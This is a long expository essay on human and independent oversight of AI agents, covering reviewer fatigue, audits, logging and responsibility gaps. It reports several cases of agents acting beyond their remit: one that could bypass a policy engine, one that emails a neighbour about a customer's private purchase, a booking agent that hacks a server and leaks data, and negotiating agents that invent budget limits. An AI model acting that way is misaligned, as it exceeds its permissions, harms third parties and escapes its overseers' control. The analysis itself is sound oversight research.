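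The refund agent's instructions require it to pass ineligible claims to a person, so formally it never refuses a claim by itself. Suppose staff uphold 99 percent of the refusals it recommends, after a few seconds each. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court might treat the agent's recommendation as the decision. That would extend the ruling somewhat, since it concerned a score that one company sold to others. Article 22 would also apply only if the refusal affected the customer seriously enough, and losing $20 on a lamp may not. But a retailer can't safely assume that adding a person takes the process outside Article 22, especially if that person almost never disagrees.

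A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the reviewer isn't checking, because the agent may usually be right. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are false. A reviewer who finds and rejects all 30 approves 97 percent. A reviewer who rejects 30 claims at random also approves 97 percent, but catches only about one of the false ones. Someone has to know which claims were false to tell the two reviewers apart.

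### How often reviewers notice

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine tells them. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described in 1999, some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events when the aid failed to mention them, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

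In 2022, Ben Green applied such findings to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also thought that the policies do further harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit it to public review before adopting a system. Article 14 adopts only part of this idea. It requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but overseers who are aware of the bias can still give in to it.

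Anthropic has since run a much larger test, with AI agents. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent). The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

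The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Companies that keep a person as a backstop behind good software often hope for a much larger improvement.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have hurt them. A programmer protecting her company's database might be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful too.

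Figures from ordinary use point the same way. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions and because users chose their own settings, which means the two groups may have been doing different work.

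Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about terminal commands. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this behavior to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

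### When output outgrows review

Individual reviewers get tired, and an organisation can also run out of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company nearly reached the target in ten months, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

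| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Early 2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | Early 2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a roughly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests with little more than a click. She wasn't treating the AI's code more lightly than human-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and spent about 20 percent longer in it.

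This didn't obviously damage the product. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The data can't show whether much of the old review caught little, the AI tools caught what people used to, or the damage has yet to appear.

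Some companies conclude that people should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Developers surveyed for the paper said that AI review tools help with quality and speed, but those who used such tools did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews.

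### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the retailer extends its agents to purchasing, deliveries and pricing until it runs 200 of them, each asking for approval six times an hour. That makes 1,200 requests an hour. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking each hour's requests takes 3,600 minutes, enough to occupy 60 reviewers working without a break.

Each of the retailer's ten reviewers receives 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each request. At that pace, a reviewer reaches her fiftieth request after 25 minutes. By their fiftieth request, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20. If the reviewers took three minutes per request, the team could handle 200 an hour, and the queue would grow by 1,000 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 8,000 requests would be waiting, and the whole team would need another 40 hours to review them.

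The retailer can hire 50 more people, slow the agents down or find 1,000 requests an hour that don't need human review. Otherwise, the reviewers will look at each request for 30 seconds, and the company will have chosen that standard without recording it.

### Load limits and triage

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a load limit, which caps the number of requests a reviewer may handle in a given period and is lower for riskier work. It also proposes that the company track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they refuse. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. For the retailer, a limit of 20 requests an hour per person would preserve three minutes for each request.

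The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that load limits would help somewhat. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. A rested reviewer will still approve a command if they can't see what it will do or don't understand it.

Triage reduces the number of approval requests. Software decides on low-risk, reversible actions, and people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new, that affect outsiders, or for which the system's confidence is low. The retailer could let its agents replace a $12 phone case without asking but require approval before they close a customer's account. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track which code people no longer read.

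Triage depends on the sorting rule, because a dangerous request in the wrong category gets no human attention. A customer who wants $740 without a review might make two claims of $370, so the rule has to add up claims from the same person. Novelty is harder to define, because the software has to detect that a request differs from earlier ones. The head of customer operations should approve the sorting rule as part of her risk acceptance, and reviewers should check a random sample of the requests it let through.

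### Planted errors

A company can test its reviewers by planting requests it knows are bad and counting how many they refuse. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose the retailer plants 50 false claims in a month and its reviewers refuse 30, a detection rate of 60 percent. If they also refuse 12 false claims that were not planted, about 20 such claims probably arrived and 8 got through. With only 50 planted claims, the true detection rate could be from about 45 to 74 percent, so the number that got through could be between 4 and 15. This range is still far more informative than the approval rate.

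*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests reusing real past cases. Reviewers first judge them with plenty of time, and the retailer later slips similar cases into the normal queue. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20 with plenty of time but only 9 out of 20 in the queue, the difference comes mainly from workload, and more staff would help. If they catch 9 both times, the retailer should improve the screen or the training instead.

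Planted errors test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so a good score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new type of fraud. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. The planted claims must never lead to a real payment, so the payment system has to identify them even though the reviewers can't.

### Power to stop and reverse

Reviewers should also be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, hand the work back to people and reverse actions that aren't yet final. Reversing actions requires some preparation. If the retailer holds each refund for two hours before sending the money, a reviewer who discovers a fraud at noon can cancel every refund the agent has approved since ten. An email can't be recalled once the customer has read it, but the system could hold riskier emails for a few minutes. Stopping an agent must also stop any agents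 working under it.

If staff keep handling a sample of claims to maintain their skills, the retailer can also compare their decisions with the agent's.

All of these remedies are plausible, and some are standard practice in other industries, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* does not measure how well they work for AI agents. Researchers have good evidence that heavy workloads and repetition weaken review, but they know much less about how much limiting the workload helps, whether planted errors keep people alert or only measure their inattention, and whether results from programmers apply to people who approve refunds. A retailer that adopts these measures should test them on its own staff, and it can do so cheaply with planted claims.

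### The moral crumple zone

Suppose one of the ten reviewers approves a false $4,000 claim after looking at it for 30 seconds. The log contains her name and the time. The retailer could easily conclude that the controls worked, that the agent correctly asked for approval, and that a careless employee let the claim through.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also considers how automation had left them with little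 practice at flying by hand and then suddenly returned control to them in confusing conditions.

Oversight policies can create such positions on purpose or by neglect. Green objected to these policies partly because they let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for a faulty system to the front-line staff who operate it. Reed and colleagues recognise that people may come to "rubber-stamp" an AI system's suggestions, and they make the regulated firm responsible for preventing this through training and how it organises work.

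Responsibility requires both knowledge and control, so it is fair to name a reviewer as accountable only for decisions she was in a position to make. A reviewer who approves a sofa claim with another customer's name visible in the picture should have to explain herself if she had three minutes, the photographs and the power to refuse. If she had only 30 seconds and a one-line summary, the manager who set the workload should have to explain instead, along with the head of customer operations, who accepted the risk on the assumption that someone was checking.

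The approval record should include what the screen displayed, how long the reviewer spent on the request and how many others she had already handled that day, because otherwise an investigator will find only her name.

However, reviewers could blame the workload for every mistake. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving them a "hold" button, which leaves a request undecided without counting against them, and by expecting them to use it when they can't check something properly. A reviewer who could have held a request but approved it anyway has much less of an excuse. If reviewers hold 1,000 requests an hour, the manager who decided that ten people were enough is responsible for the backlog.

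## Independent audit of agents and their records

When a reviewer at a retailer approves a false $4,000 claim after 30 seconds, her manager would like to blame her, and she would like to blame her workload. The retailer's directors can resolve the dispute only if they have records that neither person could have changed and an examiner who reports to neither of them.

### Logging, monitoring, audit and certification

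A supplier that calls its agent "fully audited" may mean only that the agent keeps a log. Logging records what happened. Monitoring checks the agent's activity while it runs and raises an alarm if, for example, refunds triple within an hour. In an audit, an independent party compares the evidence with stated criteria. Certification is a formal statement that a product, or a company's processes, met a standard when examined.

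The refund agent could have a complete log that nobody reads, an alarm threshold too high to ever be reached, or a certificate that no longer describes it. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), discusses the last problem for AI tools that audit firms use. A firm certifies a tool for a particular use, and may need to recertify it if an update changes how well it works, if staff want to use it for something materially different, or if enough time has passed. Like a risk acceptance, a certificate for an agent that pays refunds wouldn't cover it once it can cancel orders.

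A certificate can also cover less than its name suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that include model development under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that examiners under this standard check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. Neither company has published its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies from the standard.

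### What a replayable log proves

In the policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues describe, each log entry stores the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action, the shared record, the version of the policies in force, the score and the engine's decision. Since a policy always returns the same score for the same inputs, an auditor can rerun the logged version on the stored inputs and check whether the result matches.

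In the week when the software company forgot to install the retailer's new 30-day return period, the agent refunded $180 for a lamp that a customer had bought 45 days earlier. The auditor reruns the recorded policies on the stored inputs and gets 0.02, the same score as in the log. She now knows that the engine was still using the 60-day version, so the eligibility rule returned 0, and that no other rule raised the score enough to stop the payment. If her rerun had given 0.4, she would know that somebody had altered the log entry or that the engine had run different policies from the ones it recorded.

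She can't replay the agent this way, or a second model that judged the agent's email, because either might give a different result when run again.

### What replay cannot prove

An auditor can replay every entry in the log and still miss refunds that were never recorded. Kaptein and colleagues assume that every action passes through the engine, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved it. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the engine by contacting the payment service directly. If the log records a script as one step, the auditor also can't see what the script did.

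The auditor therefore needs a record that the retailer's own systems didn't produce. If the payment provider lists 20,012 refunds for the month and the log contains 20,000, she has 12 refunds to trace. This comparison, which accountants call reconciliation, works well for money because another company also records the payments. It works less well for data, since the agent could read a customer's address without any outside company recording it.

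A log can also contain errors that a replay won't reveal. In Kyvvu's engine, the shared record may lag slightly when many agents act at once, so the engine might allow an email because it hasn't yet registered what another agent just read. A replay from the same outdated record would give the same mistaken score. Deliberate changes are a greater worry. If the software company stores the log, it could change the version number for the week of its mistake and recalculate every score to match. The retailer can guard against this by sending each entry, as the engine creates it, to storage that the software company can't edit.

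Replay doesn't show that a rule was right either. In the lamp case, it would confirm that the engine correctly applied a return period the retailer had already abolished. The auditor would find the mistake by comparing the engine's version of the rule with the published policy and the lawyers' advice.

The log also does not prove that an approver had authority. For example, before an agent issues a $740 refund, the engine may check that an approval appears on the agent's path. But the team leader who gave the approval could have moved to the marketing department in May and kept her old login. Only the retailer's staff records would show that she no longer had authority to approve anything.

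All this evidence contains private information, including addresses and photographs of people's living rooms. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a company could keep scores and decisions available for audit, and open the contents of each step only to investigate incidents. That protects customers, but an auditor without access to the contents may be unable to replay a rule that depended on what an email said. The retailer and the auditor should agree in advance when she may see the contents.

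### How much evidence current agents leave

Auditors of many agents would have much less than this to work with. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the "bill of materials", a list of the components in a piece of software, to describe what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and what evidence it leaves. The paper describes 13 open-source agents in this way, including AutoGPT and OpenHands.

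Their auditability score runs from 0 to 100. It depends on what kinds of logs an agent keeps, how well they resist tampering, how long they last, whether anyone controls changes to the prompts, and whether the source of the agent's description is recorded. It also depends on whether each tool's description has a hash, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if someone changes the text. Coding agents had the highest mean score, 34.6. Retrieval agents, which look up documents to answer questions, had the lowest, 21.0, and systems of several cooperating agents fell between them. Dutta and Moharir conclude that many agents have considerable powers but don't leave enough evidence to reconstruct an incident reliably.

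The study scored only thirteen agents in three groups, so one unusual agent could noticeably change a group's mean. The scores reflect how the agents are set up, and Dutta and Moharir didn't stage an incident to test whether investigators could work out what had happened. A company that deploys one of these agents might also add its own logging. The study is therefore a good reason not to rely on an open-source agent's standard settings, but it doesn't show how auditable agents are inside companies.

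The low score for retrieval agents matters for the refund case because the agent looks up the return policy before it pays. Without a record of the retrieved text, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had an old policy or misread the current one.

A bill of materials could also help an auditor find out whether an agent has changed since the risk owner accepted its risk. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their descriptions, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging, and their software identified all 33 correctly. But the software only compares written descriptions, so if an engineer gives the refund agent a new tool and doesn't update its description, the software will find no difference.

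### Why the builder should not be the only judge

Suppose the engineer who wrote the retailer's fraud filter also tests it. She will probably test the tricks she had in mind when she wrote it. If it never occurred to her that a customer might split one large claim into two small ones, neither the filter nor the test will catch it. If she did find a flaw, she would have to report her own mistake, perhaps in the week her manager wants to launch.

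Many large organisations separate these jobs according to the "three lines model" of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks, which at the retailer means the head of customer operations and her staff. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise them and challenge their decisions. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of both groups and reports to the board, so the head of customer operations can't quietly remove a finding she dislikes. An external auditor comes from outside the company.

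Neither internal nor external auditors are completely independent. Bodkin and colleagues warn that managers may press internal auditors to withhold bad findings to keep a release on schedule. An external auditor may depend on the company for fees, data or access to its models. The problem is worse with frontier laboratories because there are so few of them that an auditor that offends one may lose much of its business.

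The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues consider is a compulsory external audit by an auditor the company doesn't choose. They also want a separate board to oversee the auditors, regular rotation, and a ban on auditors reviewing work they contributed to or supervised. The drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the system before she can ask good questions about it. Bodkin and colleagues allow about two weeks for this at a laboratory, which seems short for anyone who hasn't built similar systems.

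### Comprehension audits

An auditor can examine a log without finding out whether anyone at the company understands the system that produced it. This problem is growing at AI laboratories, where models now write most of the code. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to an independent examiner.

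The evidence offered for the proposal is data on code changes from 224 organisations that publish AI software. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46 percent for other changes. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as before, but each line was still getting less human attention.

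Each comprehension audit examines one "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how a laboratory trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for the contribution, even if hundreds of agents did the work. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because something suggests that nobody has looked at them closely. They study the code, the results and the records of past decisions, then question the contributors for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

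At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The contributors need to understand the design, the code and their process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't yet do that.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the contributors have supplied what was missing. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything and require the laboratory to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to the board that oversees the auditors, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

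A laboratory can audit only a small share of its work, so the number of audits matters. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90 percent chance. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect widespread ignorance, but they are likely to miss a single badly understood change that causes an accident.

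Contributors might try to cram, by studying the code after they learn of the audit or by having an AI system supply their answers. Bodkin and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- The auditors prepare without telling the contributors, and then hold the meeting at short notice. If it doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply as after a failure until it does.
- The questions concern what the contributors understood when they did the work, and they must disclose anything they learned later.
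- The auditors depart from their prepared questions when an answer sounds rehearsed, and check answers against records from the time.
- Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.
- Nobody faces discipline or a worse performance review because of a poor answer, which reduces the reason to cheat.

The last safeguard may be the hardest to maintain, because even if a manager promises not to punish anyone, a researcher's colleagues will know if her answers hold up a major release. The notice period is also difficult to set. Its length is left open, and a capable engineer may be able to learn a small change in a few days. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will instead encourage people to study code before accepting it, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked an automated system's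 work more carefully.

No laboratory has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues give two worked examples, but both are fictional, and Claude wrote the first drafts. They propose a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors would complete at least 22 audits. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, and it would impose no binding restrictions. One measure of success would be whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90 percent of the time. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, the laboratory couldn't tell whether its staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect ignorance. The auditors might find out by including a few contributions that the laboratory already knows its staff understand poorly.

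### What laws and pledges require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Kaptein and colleagues think a policy engine's log would meet this requirement, since it includes the engine's decisions as well as the agent's actions. Like the rules on human oversight, the requirement will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. Article 12 doesn't itself require anyone independent to examine the records.

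In 2026, Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Bodkin and colleagues cite among the rules that are leading laboratories to adopt more formal procedures. They know of no published scheme that lets development continue only if staff show that they understand what they are building. California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment wouldn't make an auditor competent, but a company in the retailer's position could check whether an auditor was enrolled and report any misconduct.

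On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its structure resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor, and must see that the company fixes any problems.

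The accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or set a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they do, two of them could each publish a clean report after tests of very different difficulty, and an outsider would have no way to compare the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes the phrase "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms. The phrase is fair about enforcement, since a company that ignores the accord breaks no law, but it is a little harsh on an agreement that brings in outside auditors.

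Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", independent examiners who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The research group METR examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas an embedded evaluator could raise concerns before anything went wrong. Anthropic has called on governments to make such access compulsory. Bodkin and colleagues see these evaluators as the natural choice to carry out comprehension audits, although neither company has promised to let them test what its staff understand. The evaluators' position will also be delicate as long as the company can ask them to leave.

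### Whether AI can audit AI

Thousands of agents do far more than a human auditor can read, but a model can read nearly all of it. Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 20,000 tasks in a month involved a violation. An auditor who checks 200 tasks at random has about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one of them. If a model read all 20,000, recognised nine in ten violations and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the proper tasks, she would have about 209 cases to examine, roughly as many as before, and nine of them would be real violations.

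The FRC accepts much of this argument for financial audits. It notes that AI tools can test every item where auditors used to test a sample, although the result for each item may be less conclusive. An auditor may accept a greater risk of errors from the tool if the whole audit becomes more likely to detect a serious misstatement. The FRC also allows a firm to review a tool's output less extensively if the tool has performed well in testing and staff know how to use it.

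The example depends on the auditing model recognising violations that the agent didn't. If both models classify a coffee machine with grounds in it as unused, the audit will approve every such refund. If two checks each miss 10 percent of violations, together they miss 1 percent when their mistakes are unrelated and 10 percent when their mistakes are identical. The FRC recommends using different models for this reason, but thinks even the same model can review its own work usefully if its instructions give it a different aim. It also warns that a small error can grow as one component passes it to the next, which could happen if a second model summarises the first one's findings for a third.

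The laboratories may have the least protection against shared mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding without proof that such checks are adequate. Human reviewers don't meet that demanding standard either. Anthropic's human testers missed most of the dangerous commands that its automated check blocked. A sensible test of fault-finding is to plant some known violations in the records and compare how many the model, the human auditor and the two together find.

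Someone has to answer for the audit's conclusion, however the comparison turns out. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable" and that the regulator's new guidance doesn't change this. The firm and its Responsible Individual, the person with authority to sign the audit report, remain responsible for the quality of the audit and can't pass that responsibility to the company that made the tool. The guidance covers audits of company accounts, so it doesn't bind whoever audits the refund agent, but the retailer could put the same condition in the auditor's contract.

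An auditor's signature would mean little if she accepted the model's findings without checking them. Bodkin and colleagues let their auditors use AI to explore and learn about the code, but require them to run the meeting and justify their grades from their own understanding. An auditor of the refund agent could work in a similar way, recording which model she used, how it did on the planted violations and which of its findings she checked herself. If customers later complained about a leak the model had missed, the directors could ask her why she had relied on the model, and she would have to defend her decision to skip certain checks.

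## Responsibility for acts that no person chose

An auditor can read every log of an AI agent's harmful act and find nobody who decided on it. Suppose a customer's parcel goes missing and she asks a retailer's AI agent for a refund. The agent can't confirm the delivery, so it looks up other orders from her street and emails a neighbour to ask whether he took in her pregnancy tests. He mentions the tests to her family. The agent had permission to read orders and send emails, but the retailer never told it to question neighbours, and the software company didn't imagine that it would. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes harms of this kind, where the user did not fully choose the harmful path and the developer did not specifically foresee it.

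Philosophers call the problem a responsibility gap. They use "responsibility" to mean more than having a job to do. A responsible person, in their sense, is someone who should be able to explain what she intended, or whom others can fairly blame or praise.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manual describes, because she knows from the manual what to expect and so has control. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

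Learning machines don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The lift has been changing its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, so the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. The manufacturer also cannot remove such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over the lift's behaviour to be justly responsible for it.

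In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. The designers built the weapon to choose for itself, the officer could not control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to such weapons.

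The combined argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. When a learning system acts, nobody foresees or controls the particular act.
3. The system cannot itself be responsible.
4. Some of the resulting harms call for someone who is.

If all four are true, some harms require someone to be responsible, but no one is. Sparrow infers that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and that morality and law will have to adapt.

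Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects Sparrow's argument because he thinks it is incoherent to treat the weapon as making real decisions but not being responsible for them. If the weapon doesn't really decide anything, the decisions must belong to people. This objection applies more to the word "decide" than to the problem of who is responsible. Whether or not the agent really decided to send the email, the neighbour received it, and the customer still wants to know who is responsible.

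Unlike Matthias's lift, the language model inside the refund agent normally stays the same between updates instead of learning from each case. But the agent can take different steps each time, so the claim that nobody foresees the particular act applies to it too.

### Control over the decision to deploy

The retailer controlled whether to use the agent, which tools to give it and how much testing to do first, although it did not control the email to the neighbour. Matthias acknowledges in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without a proper warning. He treats that as a separate matter, but it may be the main one for the people harmed.

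Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer. He says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't make a mistake. He is right about the individual ride, but the head of customer operations knew roughly how many wrong refunds to expect when she accepted the risk. Being unable to predict which refunds would be wrong doesn't free her of responsibility for them.

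*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) applies the same idea to criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They need not have wanted the harm or known how it would happen. A company could therefore be reckless when it deploys an agent in a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards. If the company avoids testing so that it won't learn of the danger, a court may treat that wilful blindness as knowledge.

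This reply is weaker when the deployer was careful. Suppose the retailer tested the agent thoroughly, hid most addresses from it and checked a sample of its emails every day, and the agent still wrote to the neighbour. The retailer chose to deploy the agent and can explain why, but it's hard to find anyone who deserves blame. Gervais and Nay themselves want criminal law to remain a backstop, with civil liability and regulation handling most cases.

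### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The Business Times explains that negligence law usually requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm, not how it would come about. A bank can predict that a trading agent might lose money without predicting the particular glitch. Likewise, the retailer knew that its agent might reveal private information to the wrong person, and had tested for it, although nobody had thought of neighbours.

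A case from the Singapore regulator's working group, also described in The Business Times, is harder. A user tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's information. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledges that this is serious and that it would normally have asked her first, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up. The user would hardly have expected her request to lead to a cyberattack.

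Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. The same act could be called "a cyberattack by a booking assistant", which sounds unforeseeable, or "an agent exceeding its instructions to reach its goal", which sounds almost inevitable. The deployer would be responsible for nearly everything if courts used very broad descriptions, and for nearly nothing if they used very narrow ones. What counts as foreseeable also changes with time, because a company that deploys an agent after reading about the midnight booking can't claim to be as surprised as the first user was.

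Gervais and Nay tried to show what deployers should now expect from their agents. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a small server program while they introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. The agent tried new methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. These results make it harder for a company to claim it didn't expect its agent to work around an obstacle or mislead someone.

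The evidence is modest. None of the 50 trials produced a change of goal, but the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 6 percent, and the trials covered a single programming task. Claude Code also designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both experiments with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also gives readers less reason to trust the measurements.

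### Taking on responsibility in advance

People sometimes answer for events they did not foresee or control because their role requires it. A minister may have to explain an official's mistake to parliament, and a parent may apologise for a window their child broke. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens use this idea to argue against Sparrow. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what autonomous robots do.

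This would give the customer someone to question about the email, but a blank cheque is nearly the opposite of a sound risk acceptance. If the head of customer operations had accepted responsibility for anything the agent might do, the retailer could give the press a name, but nobody would have had to consider how the agent might harm customers' privacy.

Fairness also limits who should be held responsible. A senior person who freely accepts the role, is well paid and can switch the agent off has little ground for complaint when she is held to it, but a junior reviewer who is blamed because her name is in the log has good reason to complain. The retailer could therefore make an executive answerable for the agent as a whole, including harms nobody listed, while holding her personally at fault only for her own decisions. She would have to explain the email to the neighbour, apologise and fix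 the cause, even if a careful person in her place would have done nothing differently.

### When a gap may not matter

Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap is always a problem. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks when such gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. John Danaher has argued that some gaps may be welcome because leaving certain tragic choices to machines can spare people a moral burden.

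Matthias's own examples give them some support. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible if a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay. Society bears the loss, as it does with many accidents. If the refund agent overpays someone by $3 through an odd chain of events, the retailer can write off the money without looking for someone to blame.

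Whatever one thinks about the vehicles on Mars, the neighbour's email is different because the retailer saves money by using the agent and the customer bears the harm. If nobody had to answer for such acts, companies would have a reason to hand more decisions to software, because doing so could reduce their exposure.

### Knowledge and control in different hands

In the most practical version of the gap argument, Reed and colleagues say that people along the supply chain have knowledge and control, but that no one party has enough of both at the same time. In the neighbour's case, the AI laboratory may have known that its model improvises when a search fails. The software company decided that the agent could search orders by street. The retailer knew that it sold things customers might want to keep private.

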